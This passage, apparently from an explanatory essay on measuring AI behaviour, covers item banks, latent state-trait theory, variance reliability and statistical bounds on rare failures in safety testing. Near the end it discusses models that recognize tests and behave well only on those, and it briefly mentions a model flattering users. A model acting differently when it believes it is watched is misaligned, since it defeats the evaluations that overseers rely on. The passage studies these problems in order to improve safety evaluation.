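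Researchers who have no records of use can start from an annotated item bank. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) provides one with 8,376 items for 28 tendencies, including ten of Schwartz's values. Each item states a goal and offers one option that serves it, one that gives in to the tendency, and one that is wrong for some other reason. A label gives the range of strengths of the tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a respondent should still choose the option that serves the goal. The items for each tendency cover ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so a researcher can draw items from every context and strength and state exactly what the test covers.

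The bank is not yet a validated test. A language model wrote the items, and a second one estimated the range for each item without seeing the label. The estimated range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For universalism, only 54.4% came within one level. The banks also vary in size, from 48 items for conformity to 420 for many other tendencies. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the labels, and they have not yet used the full battery to measure AI systems. Researchers can sample from a bank like this, but its contexts are high-risk cases that its developers chose, so results may differ in everyday use.

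### Good judgment counted as error

If the goal is an overall score, generalizability theory treats variation in a model's honesty across situations as error. But some of that variation may be good judgment, since an assistant may be right to tell an auditor everything and a curious stranger very little.

Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and others developed for studies of people, does not treat all such variation as error. It divides a score into a stable, a situational and a random part:

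score = trait + situational deviation + error.

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the parts as averages. A person's state is the average score they would get in one particular situation, and their trait is their average over situations. The situational deviation is the difference between the two, and error is the difference between a single score and the state. Applied to a model, suppose it averages 70 for honesty over all situations and 62 over endless runs of the charity dilemma. If one run scores 66, then

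66 = 70 − 8 + 4.

Suppose the trait, the situational deviation and measurement error have variances of 40, 40 and 20. In this theory, both the trait and the situational deviation are true variation, so reliability is (40 + 40) / 100 = 0.8. The trait's share of the total variance (consistency) and the situational share (occasion specificity) are both 0.4. Some papers, such as *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, divide by the true variance instead, which would make both shares 0.5.

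In generalizability theory, the dependability of a single answer from the same data is 40 / 100 = 0.4. The variances are the same in both theories, but generalizability theory treats the situational 40 as error, while the other theory treats it as something worth measuring. According to *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, that 40 includes both the effect of the situation itself and each person's particular reaction to it. These correspond to the situation component and the model-by-situation interaction.

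Separating the situational part of a score from error takes repeated measurements, just as separating interaction from chance does in a G study. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* used 24 tasks, each given twice, to separate variance due to trait, task, state and error. For a language model, the task part would be its reaction to a particular dilemma, which recurs whenever someone repeats that dilemma. The state part would be the effect of the occasion, such as an earlier conversation, on its answers to many dilemmas.

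A study that doesn't separate people's current state from error can overstate how much state matters. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people and had a language model estimate 26 characteristics, including ten values, from each post. About 74% of the variance was within people, and the researchers conclude that a person's current state matters more than their stable traits. But their analysis estimates state and error together, so 74% is only an upper limit on the share due to state.

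Harry and colleagues argue that the variation is not noise, partly because two ways of extracting the characteristics gave similar percentages. However, the two methods' scores for the same characteristic correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both methods measured the same traits and states with independent errors, this correlation would equal their reliability, and about 94% of the variance would be error. Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration, but shifting or stretching a scale does not lower a correlation. The two methods' whole profiles correlated at 0.71 within a post, but this could be because the characteristics fall in a similar order in most posts.

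Even a perfect separation of state from error can't explain why a model's answers change. In this invented example, a judge scores two models from 0 to 100 on how fully they disclose what they know.

| Situation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor asks about the accounts | 90 | 10 |
| A donor asks about last year's figures | 90 | 10 |
| A colleague asks about a coworker's illness | 10 | 90 |
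| A stranger asks for a client's address | 10 | 90 |

Both models average 50, and both have a variance of 1,600 between situations. The first is open about money and discreet about private matters, while the second does the opposite. No variance share can distinguish them, because squaring the deviations removes their sign and the calculation doesn't use the content of the situations.

To find the reason, a researcher can change one feature at a time, for example by having the stranger ask for the charity's public address instead of a client's. Such experiments have shown that many effects of context are systematic, but a systematic effect can still be inappropriate, as when a model flatters every user who states an opinion.

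Whether a change is appropriate depends on a standard, which researchers can build into the score. They could write a rule that requires openness about the accounts and discretion about private matters, then rate how well each answer follows it. People could read the rule, even if they disagreed with it. The first model would score high in all four situations and the second low in all four, so the interaction between model and situation would become a difference between the models. ASSERT works in a similar way, since its judge applies each criterion only if the conversation gave the model a chance to meet or break it.

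Variation between situations makes an overall score less certain even when the variation is appropriate. If a model has good reasons to disclose more in some situations than in others, a test with only four situations will still estimate its average disclosure poorly. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the variation a fault in the model, but the test still needs as many situations.

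### Rare failures behind a good average

Suppose a model usually scores 70 for honesty, but in 1% of situations it invents figures and scores 0. Its average falls to 69.3. The earlier test with 38 situations and five framings had an absolute standard error of 1.39 points, so it could not detect the drop. Even a more dependable average would not show whether the 0.7-point drop came from a few serious lies or from slightly vaguer answers everywhere.

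It is more informative to count serious failures separately, but a count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, we set this to 0.05. For 100 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295,

or about 3%. A model that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. For larger tests the limit is close to 3 / n.

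| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

With a million conversations, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this calculation to work out which claims a safety test can support. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, a test needs 299 prompts with no failures, which is feasible. Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A widely used benchmark has 520 prompts. If the model passes all of them, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

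These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one dilemma are not. Suppose the 100 trials are ten runs each of ten dilemmas, and a model that fails in a dilemma fails on every run. The test then has only ten independent trials, and a result with no failures is compatible with failure in up to 26% of dilemmas. The trials also have to come from the situations of interest, so the sampling problem applies to rare failures too.

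A score can also mislead when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models could tell tests from ordinary use, and others in which awareness of a test changed their behavior. Suppose a model recognizes 80 of 100 test prompts and always behaves well on those. Only the other 20 are evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use, and even if it behaves well on all 20, its failure rate there could still be about 14%. If it recognizes all 100, it will behave equally well across wordings, runs and judges. A G study would attribute that behavior to the model, and the score would look very dependable.

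Researchers can treat realism as a facet by giving the model the same situation once as an obvious test and once inside ordinary work. A difference in its responses would be a warning, but finding none would prove little, since the model may have recognized both as tests.

For rare failures, a deliberate search is usually more efficient than a larger random sample. In Kaur's illustrative example, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence about the one-in-1,000 rate. The advantage depends on the gap between the two percentages, so a search that makes nearly every model fail is almost useless for distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. Estimating how often failures occur in use still requires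 a random sample.

Nobody knows these two percentages for most real searches, but researchers can estimate them using models whose behavior they already know. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a safety test on models deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses the misbehavior, a clean result for an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model is safe. They add that this check assumes the models don't adapt their answers to the test, which becomes harder to defend as models get better at recognizing tests.
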